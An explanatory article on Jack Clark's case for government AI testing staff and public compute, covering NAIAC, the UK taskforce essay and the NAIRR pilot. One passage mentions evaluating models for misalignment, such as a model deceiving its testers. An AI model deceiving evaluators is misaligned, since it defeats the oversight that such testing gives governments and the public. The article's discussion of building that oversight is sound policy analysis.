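# Jack Clark's case for government AI expertise and public compute

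## Who is Jack Clark, and how has he advised the US government?

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Since at least 2021 he has argued that governments should be able to examine AI themselves, with their own staff, tests and computers, so that they don't have to rely on what AI companies choose to tell them. He has made this argument in papers, in a newsletter and before Congress. In 2022 he joined the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a federal panel of outside experts that advises the President on AI.

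### Career

Clark began as a reporter. He wrote about supercomputers and neural networks for publications ranging from The Register to BusinessWeek, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. He then became policy director of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and left to help found Anthropic, where he was head of policy. By June 2026, when the magazine Reason interviewed him, he was Anthropic's head of public benefit and led the newly launched Anthropic Institute, a forum within the company for the philosophical, political and practical problems that AI raises.

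Throughout these years he has written Import AI, a newsletter on AI research and policy. Its readership has grown from more than 25,000 people, according to NAIAC (2023), to more than 100,000 a week, according to ITU's later profile.

Since leaving journalism, Clark has worked for two companies that build the most advanced AI systems. He knows from that work what a government would need to check such a company's claims, and he also has a stake in how the government does so.

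### Terms and agencies

Much of what Clark proposes depends on compute, the computing power that developers need to train, run and test AI systems. Specialised chips called GPUs usually supply it, and the largest training runs need so many GPUs that only a few companies can afford them. Public compute is computing power that a government pays for and provides to researchers or other users who could not buy it themselves.

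A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier models of 2023 are far behind those of 2026. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For instance, an evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the US agency for measurement and technical standards. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that organisations can use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

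The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme to give academic researchers compute, data, models and training. A pilot began in January 2024.

The federal AI testing centre, also in the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced AI models and develops better ways to test them. According to NAIAC's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024), NIST launched it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it was called CAISSI.

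### The law behind NAIAC

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. The Act set up a National AI Initiative to coordinate federal work on AI and a small White House office to manage it. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, the committee advises the President and that office on thirteen subjects, such as American competitiveness, the state of AI science (including progress toward artificial general intelligence), the workforce, legal accountability and the balance of federal funding. A subcommittee deals with AI in law enforcement. In the next section of the law, Congress ordered a task force to study whether and how to build the NAIRR.

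The committee can only advise. It must report to the President and Congress at least once every three years, but the statute does not require either to reply. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) estimates the committee's yearly cost at about $750,000 for meetings, travel and contract support, plus the time of two full-time staff.

### Clark's appointment

The Commerce Department announced the new committee in September 2021, as IPWatchdog's *Commerce Department Announces National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) reported, and invited nominations from the public. It received 487 by the October deadline. On 14 April 2022 it named the first 27 members, and NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists "Jack Clark, Anthropic" among them. The committee first met on 4 May 2022.

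Based on the affiliations on that list, twelve of the 27 members worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chipmaker Nvidia. Seven came from universities. The other eight came from nonprofits, the AFL-CIO union federation and a software trade association, and nobody on the committee came from OpenAI.

The U.S. Department of Commerce set committee terms at three years, and the Secretary could allow a second consecutive term. Clark's first term would therefore have ended around the spring of 2025. The committee's May 2024 paper on AI safety still listed him as a member, two years into that term.

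Members served without pay as special government employees, a status that brings outside experts under federal conflict-of-interest law. According to NAIAC's first report, each candidate filed a financial disclosure and certified that they were not a registered lobbyist. Once appointed, members had to stay out of deliberations and votes on matters in which they or their employer had a financial interest, unless an exception or a waiver applied. The 2024 charter reserves this status for people appointed for their own expertise and classifies those who sit on behalf of an outside interest as "Representatives". Formally, then, Clark served as an individual expert and not as Anthropic's delegate. Members who mentioned their seat in their own public statements had to add that the views were not the committee's.

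### What the committee recommended in 2023

NAIAC's first report, completed in May 2023, contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. Several of them resemble what Clark has asked for elsewhere.

The committee urged the White House to work with Congress on the plan that the NAIRR Task Force had published that January. It reasoned that the data and compute needed for serious AI research had moved out of reach of students, nonprofits, local agencies and small businesses. But it cautioned against "the further centralization of power within industry", since public money could strengthen the companies that already dominated the field if only a few providers supplied the resource. It backed the Task Force's proposal to spread the supply over several providers and rotate them.

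The committee judged that NIST did not have enough money for the work Congress had given it. The Act had authorised more than $1 billion for fiscal year 2021 across several agencies, including NIST, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress never appropriated the full sum. The committee did not name a figure, but it wanted NIST to have a sufficient and sustained budget to work on standards, hire more technical and social-science staff, and build testbeds, which are shared settings with data and procedures for testing many AI systems in the same way.

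The committee gave more specific advice on federal AI staff. The White House AI office had been without a director since August 2022, and for most of its existence had run on the equivalent of three full-time employees, all on loan from other agencies. The committee asked for at least six, preferably permanent. It also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer to coordinate policy across government and a senior AI official in each department.

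Below that level, the committee saw a shortage of people. Federal salaries could not match private ones, and slow hiring and security clearance drove candidates away; one agency had reported more than 2,000 open positions that required digital skills. The committee's most ambitious proposal was a United States Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university modeled on the military academies. Its first class would have about 500 students, and graduates would have to work for the government for five years. The committee took the idea from an earlier federal commission on AI and national security, and added courses in social science and public administration. It also recommended AI career tracks for civil servants, training for existing staff, short-term placements for outside specialists and easier immigration for foreign specialists.

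The committee also proposed an AI Research and Innovation Observatory. Its staff would measure technical progress in AI around the world, track what federal agencies were funding and using, and brief officials on the results. The committee complained that the government made decisions about AI investment without reliable data, even about its own programmes.

### How much of this was Clark's work

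The public record doesn't show that Clark wrote any of these recommendations, but he was in two of the five working groups that drafted the committee's report, according to its membership lists. The group on leadership in research and development was responsible for setting out a long-term vision for federal investment in AI research. The group on US leadership and competitiveness examined how the White House AI office worked and how the government should organise its AI activities.

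The NAIRR and observatory proposals both appear under the research theme, which matches the first group's brief. The observatory also resembles a 2021 proposal by Clark and the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone that governments measure and monitor AI development. Clark may have contributed to the observatory proposal, but nine people sat in that working group, several with research careers of their own, and he was not the only person with the idea of tracking AI progress. It is even harder to connect him to the NIST and staffing proposals, because the report's four themes do not correspond neatly to the five groups.

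The committee presented the report as the consensus of all its members, but added that it did not necessarily represent each member's complete opinion. Later documents add little about Clark's role. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), from a public meeting on 22 February, list him as a member but don't show what he argued for. The recommendations are therefore best treated as the committee's, and Clark's own views are on record elsewhere under his name.

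### The committee since 2023

The committee sped up in its second year, reorganising its working groups and holding public sessions nearly every month, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced four more members, including Aneesh Chopra, the first US Chief Technology Officer. NIST filed the committee's new charter the same month.

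On 28 January 2025, eight days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the committee approved a draft report for his administration, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. Much of the advice in NAIAC (2025) was familiar, but the committee now tied it to executive orders from Trump's first term and emphasized American competitiveness more. It asked the administration to extend the NAIRR pilot and fund it further, fully staff the White House AI office, and increase funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute.

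The committee put the institute's budget at about $10 million and compared it with the roughly $290 billion that venture capitalists had invested in AI over five years. The comparison is loose, since testing models costs far less than building an industry. The narrower point was that the institute had to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies receiving that investment.

In March 2025, a person familiar with the report told Nextgov/FCW that the committee had voted on a final version (*AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations*, 2025). The report was to go first to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, then to the White House.

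The committee showed little sign of activity by the summer of 2026. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated on 22 July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings and no longer named the members, though readers could email for a list. NIST was still accepting nominations, and noted that members might have to advise on topics from the administration's AI Action Plan.

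The committee still exists in law. Congress exempted it from the rule that closes most federal advisory committees after two years unless they are renewed, and its 2024 charter runs until September 2028. Its future may depend on Congress. A House subcommittee held a hearing in January 2026 to inform a renewal of the Act that established it, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

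Whether Clark received a second term is unclear. ITU's profile, which gives his recent titles at Anthropic, makes no mention of the committee.

### Roles outside the federal government

Clark has held several other advisory posts, some of which can be mistaken for government appointments. *Jack Clark*, a profile by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists most of them. He has co-chaired the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford University project that publishes yearly data on AI. He has also co-chaired a working group on AI and compute at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. He has been an expert member of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, and a non-resident fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. More recently he became a commissioner on an ITU commission on global AI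 governance.

The US government takes part in some of these bodies, but none of the posts made Clark an adviser to the President or put him under federal ethics rules. His biographies at NAIAC, ITIF and ITU list no federal body he has sat on other than NAIAC, and there is no evidence of another.

Clark has testified to Congress on both the NAIRR and the federal testing of AI. He appeared as a witness for the company that employed him, not as a government adviser, and his requests were the company's as well as his own.

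## Why does Clark think governments need their own AI experts?

Clark made the case most fully in August 2021, the year he helped found Anthropic. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build the staff and tools to track what AI systems can do and how they affect people. OpenAI, where Clark then worked, had already recommended something similar when it released GPT-2, an early language model. Clark still stood by that recommendation in June 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog.

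### The argument of 2021

Clark argues that companies release AI systems faster than governments learn about them, so officials often discover a problem when the product is already in wide use. When he made this argument, companies such as Clearview AI had recently spread facial recognition quickly, and new "deepfake" techniques had made it easier to manipulate video. Governments usually respond to such surprises by calling in experts. Clark thought this was too slow and haphazard, partly because an official who isn't already following the field may not know when to call them.

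They thought governments could get the missing information without much difficulty. AI researchers publish much of their work openly and score their systems on shared tests, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A government could follow those scores, count papers by subject and country, and estimate how much compute went into a given result. It could also anticipate some developments, because the technologies surprising governments in 2021 had been in development for more than a decade, and researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs.

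A government with this information could act earlier, and it would not always need to regulate. It could publish a ranking of the fairest systems, so that buyers could compare them and companies would compete to rank well. It could fund research on weaknesses the tests exposed. If it did regulate, it could check whether products met the rules. Whittlestone and Clark compared this to how governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads.

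This last step is less secure than the others, because a government can have good information and not use it. The paper recognises part of this problem when it warns that a government might set up a "measurement body" that has little contact with the people making decisions. It therefore suggests starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a need that a department already has. One pilot would track which jobs companies use AI for. Another would run a competition to find vulnerabilities in widely used computer vision systems.

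The paper distinguishes measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, and monitoring means repeating a measurement over time to track changes and inform policy. For instance, a government measures when it tests how well a speech recogniser understands regional accents, and monitors when it repeats the test on each new version. It can learn more by comparing trends. If AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, a government might spend more on cyber defence.

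### What to keep in-house and what to contract out

Whittlestone and Clark gave three reasons for governments to do this themselves rather than buy reports from a university or a consultancy. Staff who work close to policymakers can measure what policymakers need to know and get the results to them in time. The work trains public servants, who can then advise other departments and deal better with companies and academics. And a government that owns its tools can reuse them for new questions, so it depends less on outsiders.

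They still expected governments to need much outside help. A government might define a project, such as reading research papers to judge how fast image generators were improving, and pay specialists to do it. But it should set the objectives itself and keep the core datasets, search tools and indexes.

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark limited what the government could examine. Officials would look only at what was commercially available and would not seek more information about a company than an ordinary customer could expect to get. Whittlestone and Clark allowed some exceptions in security work, where companies and governments might privately share confidential information about emerging threats. The limit made the proposal easy for companies to accept, but it also meant that a government would usually know nothing about a system that a company had built but neither sold nor publicly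 described.

### The example of facial recognition

The paper's main example is bias in facial recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial systems that classify faces by gender. They found that the systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. They tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The 2021 paper also lists Amazon and Kairos, but researchers audited those two in a 2019 follow-up. IBM responded by updating its system to reduce the bias.

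NIST ran a much larger test in 2019. It evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found significant differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups, and published about 1,200 additional pages of analysis that identified problems in particular systems. Two researchers had already shown that the problem existed, and NIST could show how far it extended across the industry. Gender Shades, the independent audit, had also built on a dataset and a method that NIST developed earlier.

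Both tests measured systems at a single point in time, but companies keep updating their products, so a system that passed may behave differently a few months later. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test commercial systems continuously, using existing datasets so that nobody had to collect new pictures of people's faces. Officials could then see when a system fell short of a standard, and companies would have a reason to fix disparities before the next results came out. If governments had also monitored the research, they could have seen from rising scores on image recognition tests that commercial products were on the way, and had time to audit them before release.

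Facial recognition is a favourable example because the tester knows the right answer for every photograph and can use one dataset to test many companies' products. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and plan a cyberattack, and no fixed set of questions covers everything it might do. The case for government staff is arguably stronger for such models, but testing them is much harder.

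### Three predictions

The paper ends with predictions of what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not build this capacity:

- Companies would take advantage of the lack of measurement to deploy AI that harmed third parties, and governments would not have the tools to respond.
- The gap between what companies knew and what governments knew would widen. Unpleasant surprises would then push lawmakers into hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws.
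- Others would fill the gap. Most likely, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests more than the public.

### The UK taskforce and the "public option"

The United Kingdom set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, reportedly with about £100 million, to work on large general-purpose AI models. In his 5 July 2023 essay *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Clark ranked the taskforce's possible tasks by priority. He wrote the essay while on paternity leave and warned that it might not match Anthropic's views.

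Clark gave top priority to letting the taskforce put any question it liked to any leading model. It could then check for itself what OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind claimed about their models. It could also run openly distributed models, such as Meta's LLaMA, on its own machines, and government experts could test a company's new model for a particular kind of misuse before its release. Clark thought about 90 percent of this work needed only an API, the connection through which outside software sends requests to a company's model. Even so, testing a model before its release gives officials access that ordinary customers don't get, which the 2021 footnote had ruled out.

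The next recommendation was better evaluations. The taskforce should look for dangerous uses, especially where the government could compare a model's answers with classified information that companies don't have. It should also test for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, such as deceiving its testers.

Clark wrote bluntly that existing tests of AI systems worked badly. In hundreds of conversations, he said, policymakers had assumed that good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed. He compared evaluating a modern AI system to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a character keeps stepping on rakes. The weakness of the tests gave governments another reason to have their own experts, one that the 2021 paper had barely mentioned. Officials who have tried to test a model themselves know how little a good score may prove, so they are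 less likely to be reassured when a company shows them one.

Clark ended the essay by explaining what the expertise was for. He expected that, by default, companies would carry out "mass regulatory capture" while building ever more advanced systems, and so gradually take over decisions about the technology. He wanted a "public option" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The phrase comes from the American debate on health care, where it means a government-run insurance plan. Clark used it more loosely, to mean that the public, academics and governments should have more say in how companies deploy AI, and he ruled out state-run AI. The first step was to help governments understand frontier models and run credible tests of their own. He did not explain how that knowledge would give them influence over a company that disliked the results.

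### From watching to requiring

Since then Clark has remained more comfortable with governments having knowledge than having power. In the 2024 remarks that Willison quoted, he called policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give back a power, and said people should be extremely cautious about granting one. In *Import AI 436*, in November 2025, he urged people who care about AI safety to study how regulation goes wrong. As an example, he cited the entrepreneur Peter Reinhardt, who had described how slow, overcautious regulators raised costs at his carbon storage and truck efficiency companies.

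In *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) advised governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need became clear. In Import AI, Clark agreed with all of its recommendations, which included hiring more technical staff and giving more money to the British and American AI testing institutes. But he questioned the claim that the proposed powers would be hard to abuse, arguing that a sufficiently motivated government could use them more forcefully than Winter and Bullock had imagined.

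Those recommendations also included laws that would compel companies to share certain information with a government agency. This went well beyond Clark's 2021 position, under which officials would have seen about as much as a customer could. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, shows why others have moved the same way. It recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. A government that monitored only published research and products on sale might miss such a model.

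Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the optionality argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that transparency laws and similar measures had felt like all that was possible, but they were not enough. By October 2026, Clark was also asking for more than information. That month he renewed his call for robust regulation of the most advanced AI and said that President Trump opposed the idea, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

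He also made a stronger version of the 2021 paper's opening claim about speed. In a lecture at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, which he published as *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers that AI would bring more change than they expected, because it was beginning to speed up science as a whole and contribute to its own development. If he is right, governments have an even greater need than in 2021 for people who can follow the field, and less time to find them.

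### Can governments hire and keep the staff?

A government can only build this expertise if skilled people are willing to work for it. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Howell (2024) predicted that the European Union and the United States would need "a veritable army of skilled people" to monitor AI. American officials had already reported a shortage because AI developers were competing for the same people. A year earlier, NAIAC had pointed to low federal pay and slow hiring. Howell also doubted that technical skill would be enough. AI systems often surprise even their developers, so in her view a regulator also needs the judgement that entrepreneurs acquire by making decisions under uncertainty.

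In *Import AI 410* (April 2025), Clark described policymakers' choice between moving existing officials onto AI and hiring new ones. Moving officials takes them away from other work that people care about. Hiring takes money, which requires a political deal with everyone else who wanted it. When the government then negotiates with AI companies, the companies will put far more people on the task and have the best information. Specialists are also scarce. In *Import AI 446* (2026), Clark quoted the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who observed that evaluation is less glamorous than building more capable models and requires an unusual mix of technical skill and feel for governance.

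The best reply is in the staffing list that Clark drew up for the UK taskforce:

| Role | Number |
|---|---|
| Engineers to build the system for running and questioning models | 3 |
| Engineers to set up and maintain the computers | 2 |
| Engineer in charge of the set of evaluations | 1 |
| Researchers, engineers and subject experts to create evaluations | 5–10 |
| Technical project managers | 2 |
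| Communications specialist | 1 |
| Full-time leader | 1 |

That adds up to 15 to 20 people. None of them would need to know how to train a frontier model, which is a rarer and more expensive skill. Clark advised renting commercial cloud computers because he expected government ones to be slow and outdated. His team would test a small number of models, whereas Howell's army would have to oversee AI across the whole economy. A government that can't recruit thousands of specialists may still be able to recruit twenty. As for Howell's point about uncertainty, Clark thought a team that tried hard to run evaluations would at least learn which risks it could not yet measure.

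The government would also have to keep the twenty people it hired. The list includes no salaries or retention plan, and Anthropic might want to hire an engineer who becomes good at testing frontier models. The shortage doesn't remove the need for such staff. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* calls for more technical expertise in government because federal agencies may still be unable to assess the risks of frontier models on their own.

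### Could independent evaluators do the work?

Nonprofits, universities and specialist firms already test AI systems, and they can often hire faster than a government. Some of Clark's own examples favour them. Gender Shades came out a year before NIST's study. In *Import AI 446* he credited METR, an independent research group, with a chart that had helped people grasp how fast AI was progressing. He also gave the UK taskforce's work on the social effects of AI a lower priority because universities, nonprofits and companies were already doing it.

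But outside evaluators can't normally compare a model's answers with classified information. Some depend on a single donor or company and may not last. Whittlestone and Clark saw this weakness in the think tanks and companies that ranked countries' AI industries. If AI companies pay for the tests, evaluators may also hesitate to publish bad results. Their paper warned that without active government involvement, companies might be able to "mark their own work".

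Good outside evaluators would reduce the number of specialists a government needs, but it would still need some. The *Radical Optionality* proposal supports a role for private evaluators but, as Clark reported in Import AI, holds that such a system would still depend on some technical competence inside government. Someone in government has to decide which evaluators to trust, what they should test and what to do when two of them disagree. AEI likewise calls for both a national standard for independent audits and more expertise in government.

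### Does the argument serve Anthropic?

Clark works for Anthropic, a company that governments would be testing, and critics have accused it of using safety policy for its own benefit. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks was responding to a post in which Clark shared his essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In the essay, Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

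Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas and held slightly different views in some, according to The Decoder. Amodei then said in a company statement that Anthropic proposed an alternative when it disagreed with a policy and shared the administration's aim of keeping America's lead in AI, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Neither reply settles whether the policies Anthropic supports would also help its business.

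Sacks's suspicion still applies to Clark's proposal, although Sacks was complaining about state laws and a team of federal testers does not by itself impose a rule on any startup. Anthropic could benefit if the government adopted tests on which its own models did well, or if testing later became a legal requirement that smaller rivals struggled to afford. A good result from a government laboratory would also help it win customers. The company had increased its lobbying by early 2026 and employed firms with ties to both parties.

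Clark had given a better answer in the UK essay, two years before Sacks's post. He warned that companies would capture governments by default, and he included Anthropic among the companies whose claims the taskforce should check. He told the taskforce to expect lobbying, and to hire technical people because a team without them would end up "brainwashed" by industry. On this view, expertise protects a government against capture because officials who can test a model themselves are harder to mislead about it.

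Clark's argument can hold even if his motives are self-interested, which the warning doesn't rule out. The argument's strength depends on how independent the government's experts are. If they use Anthropic's tests, depend on its goodwill for access to models and hope to work there next, Sacks's suspicion becomes hard to dismiss. Officials with their own tests, secure funding and a legal right to the information they need would be much better able to tell Anthropic that it was wrong.

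## Why does he want public compute for universities?

Clark also wants people outside government and the companies to be able to study large AI systems. University researchers are the obvious candidates, but they can't afford the compute. He has twice asked Congress to supply it through the NAIRR. He first did so in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), given to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2022. He asked again before the House Science Committee on 6 February 2024, weeks after the NAIRR pilot began.

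### How large experiments moved to companies

Clark told the Senate that universities ran most large-scale AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010. Over roughly the next decade, the compute behind the largest experiments grew more than 300,000-fold, and companies came to produce the vast majority of large-scale results. His source was an analysis by OpenAI, his former employer. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that companies still produced more than 90 percent of the notable models that Stanford's 2026 AI Index tracked for 2025.

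In his House testimony, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024), Clark estimated the cost of training a leading AI system in each period, using research papers and Anthropic's own data. He said Anthropic had trained systems in all the ranges from 2020 onward.

| Period | Cost of training one system |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $10,000–$100,000 |
| 2020 | $1 million–$5 million |
| 2021 and 2022 | $10 million–$20 million |
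| 2022 and 2023 | $50 million–$100 million |
| 2024 and 2025 (forecast) | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Late 2025 onward (forecast) | $1 billion |

A university could raise the first of these sums through ordinary grants. Clark blamed scaling laws for the increase. Once companies could predict how much a model would improve with more compute, a bigger training run became a safer investment.

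He hedged the last forecast, saying only that a $1 billion system was not "beyond the realm of possibility". Developers rarely publish training costs, so it's hard for outsiders to tell when a run first reached that figure. But a later projection by Anthropic implies a much higher cost. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. An H100, the Nvidia chip Clark used as his yardstick, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so five gigawatts could run about 3.5 million of them. At Clark's price of $30,000 each, they would cost around $105 billion. If the chips lasted five years, a three-month training run would account for about $5 billion of that. Anthropic was arguing for more power stations at the time, and newer chips have different prices and power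 needs, but the projection still suggests that Clark's forecast was, if anything, cautious.

### Why access through companies is not enough

Researchers could avoid these costs by using models that companies have trained. Clark called this "necessary but not sufficient". Anthropic already gave some outside researchers free or subsidised access, and he described three problems the company had encountered.

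- **Money.** Anthropic pays for the computing behind every query. It chose to bear that cost, but other companies might not.
- **Training.** Researchers need help to get good results from a model and to fix problems, which takes up the company's staff time.
- **Selection.** Anthropic mostly favoured research on AI safety, because it knew that field. Through the NAIRR pilot it had also supported work on climate change. Clark said the company didn't know whether these were the best uses of its models.

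Solving the first two difficulties doesn't require public computers. A government could pay people to teach researchers and buy the researchers access to commercial models. Choosing who gets compute is harder. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit AI laboratory Ai2, had used credits from the pilot. He wrote in Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* that managers who allocate compute must in effect tell some colleagues that their work isn't valuable. A public panel would have to do the same, but it could publish its criteria, and it wouldn't be selling the models that the researchers wanted to study.

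Independence from AI companies may be a better reason than any of the three. Like evaluators paid by a company, researchers who rely on its goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it. They also can't inspect a model's internal workings through an ordinary API. Clark came close to this argument in 2022, when he said that well-equipped academics would provide "accountability for the private sector".

### What he wants the NAIRR to do

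Clark wants the NAIRR to act as a broker between universities and AI companies. It would bring scientists together, work out which fields would gain most from frontier models, and discuss access with the companies. It could also develop shared training materials so each company wouldn't have to teach researchers separately.

Clark also wants academics to run large experiments of their own, and his ambition for this grew between the two hearings. In 2022 he conceded that industry would probably keep defining the frontier, and asked that academics get close enough to it to analyse new systems and check their safety. By 2024 he wanted them to "work at the same scale as industry", a goal he put under a heading about the federal government developing its own frontier systems. The NAIRR would also run openly available models on its own machines, where researchers could develop better tests and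 study how people might misuse such models.

Some of this compute would go to problems that companies neglect, such as managing farms and responding to natural disasters. Clark told the senators that AI for the ports of Gulfport and Seattle would work best if port employees and nearby universities helped design it. He also argued that a diagnostic system that works well at one hospital can do badly at another with different scanners, procedures and patients, so local researchers need the means to test and adjust it.

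Another aim is to train scientists. In 2024 the clearest way to learn how to build and evaluate the largest models was to join a company. Universities therefore lost researchers who would have taught the next generation. Clark suggested that the NAIRR could fund longer stays in academia or lead to related government jobs.

His most unusual argument concerns governance. If many researchers share a large public computer, someone has to decide which experiments may use a big part of it, how to test the resulting systems, and who should examine the training data. Clark wanted people to work out these questions in public, whereas most companies settled them in private. He thought the answers might also lead to "smart, lightweight regulations" for more powerful models. He noted that particle physicists already build large shared facilities. But the NAIRR will do little for governance unless it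 is big enough for researchers to work near the frontier. Otherwise its managers will seldom have to decide whether an experiment is too dangerous, and companies will have little to learn from their rules.

### The pilot and the CREATE AI Act

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, launched the pilot with other agencies. The pilot began with time on six existing national supercomputers, including two at the University of Texas, according to TACC (2024), the centre that runs those two. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donated cloud credits and other resources. A successful applicant might therefore receive hours on a public supercomputer or credits for a company's cloud service.

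By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch (2026) wrote in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that it had reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

The pilot grew out of an executive order by President Biden, which a later president could revoke. The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law. Axios (2024) reported that the House Science Committee approved a first version in September 2024, when the pilot was due to last two years. According to Senator Heinrich's office, the Senate Commerce Committee also approved a version. That Congress ended without passing either. Lambert expected the NAIRR to be dead by 1 January 2025.

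President Trump revoked Biden's order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the NAIRR pilot was still running. In March 2025 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act. The Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill faced new difficulties under the Trump administration. That July, however, the administration's AI Action Plan kept the pilot and called for a lean organisation to run the NAIRR over the longer term.

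Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the Senate bill in the spring of 2026, according to the engineering society ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved the House version by 29 votes to 0. The full House had not voted on it by early September, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass the Act by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

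The NAIRR could also become part of a more contentious bill. Roll Call (2026) reports that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a broader AI law that would establish the NAIRR and override many state AI laws. The NAIRR might then depend on the outcome of a dispute over state powers, even though no committee member voted against the programme.

NSF has meanwhile gone ahead with the NAIRR without the Act. It invited proposals for a NAIRR Operations Center in September 2025, and a year later awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the centre with its Texas counterpart. The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply compute and data, build a single website for applicants, and train and support users. As of late 2026, the NAIRR looks permanent as an organisation, but no law establishes it.

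The $35 million pays for organisation and services, at an average of $7 million a year. The NAIRR Task Force, whose plan NAIAC had endorsed, estimated in January 2023 that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of regional hubs, which will expand access to compute through partnerships with states, universities, companies and philanthropists. Even with the hubs, the funding is a small fraction of what the Task Force proposed. The CREATE AI Act would not by itself close the gap, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

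### Is the NAIRR too small to matter?

In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves estimated in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that the pilot provided about 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 billion billion calculations a second), roughly the power of 5,000 H100s. Eighteen months earlier, Clark had told the House that one technology company, identified in his footnote as Meta, expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

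5,000 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4 percent

At Clark's price, the pilot's share would be worth about $150 million and Meta's about $10.5 billion. The comparison favours the pilot, because it sets a estimate from 2025 against Meta's target for 2024. NSF gave no new total for the NAIRR's capacity when it announced the operations centre. If training one frontier model now takes roughly the power Anthropic projected, the NAIRR would have had to grow many times over just to keep its 1.4 percent.

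The compute also has to be shared. If 5,000 chips were divided equally among 900 teams, each team would get five or six. In practice the teams don't all work at once, and some need only credits for a commercial model. Lambert found his credits useful, but "nowhere near a major amount of compute". Nagar and Eaves concluded that the pilot and similar federal programmes were too small even for the large universities. More supply may not end the shortage. Clark told the Senate that Canada had been giving its academics more compute since the mid-2010s, and demand still exceeded what was available.

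A team with a few chips can examine a small open model, design a new test or teach students how training works, but it can't train a frontier model. The NAIRR pilot can therefore train scientists and support some of the safety research that Clark wanted in 2022, but it gives academics almost none of the parity with industry that he asked for in 2024.

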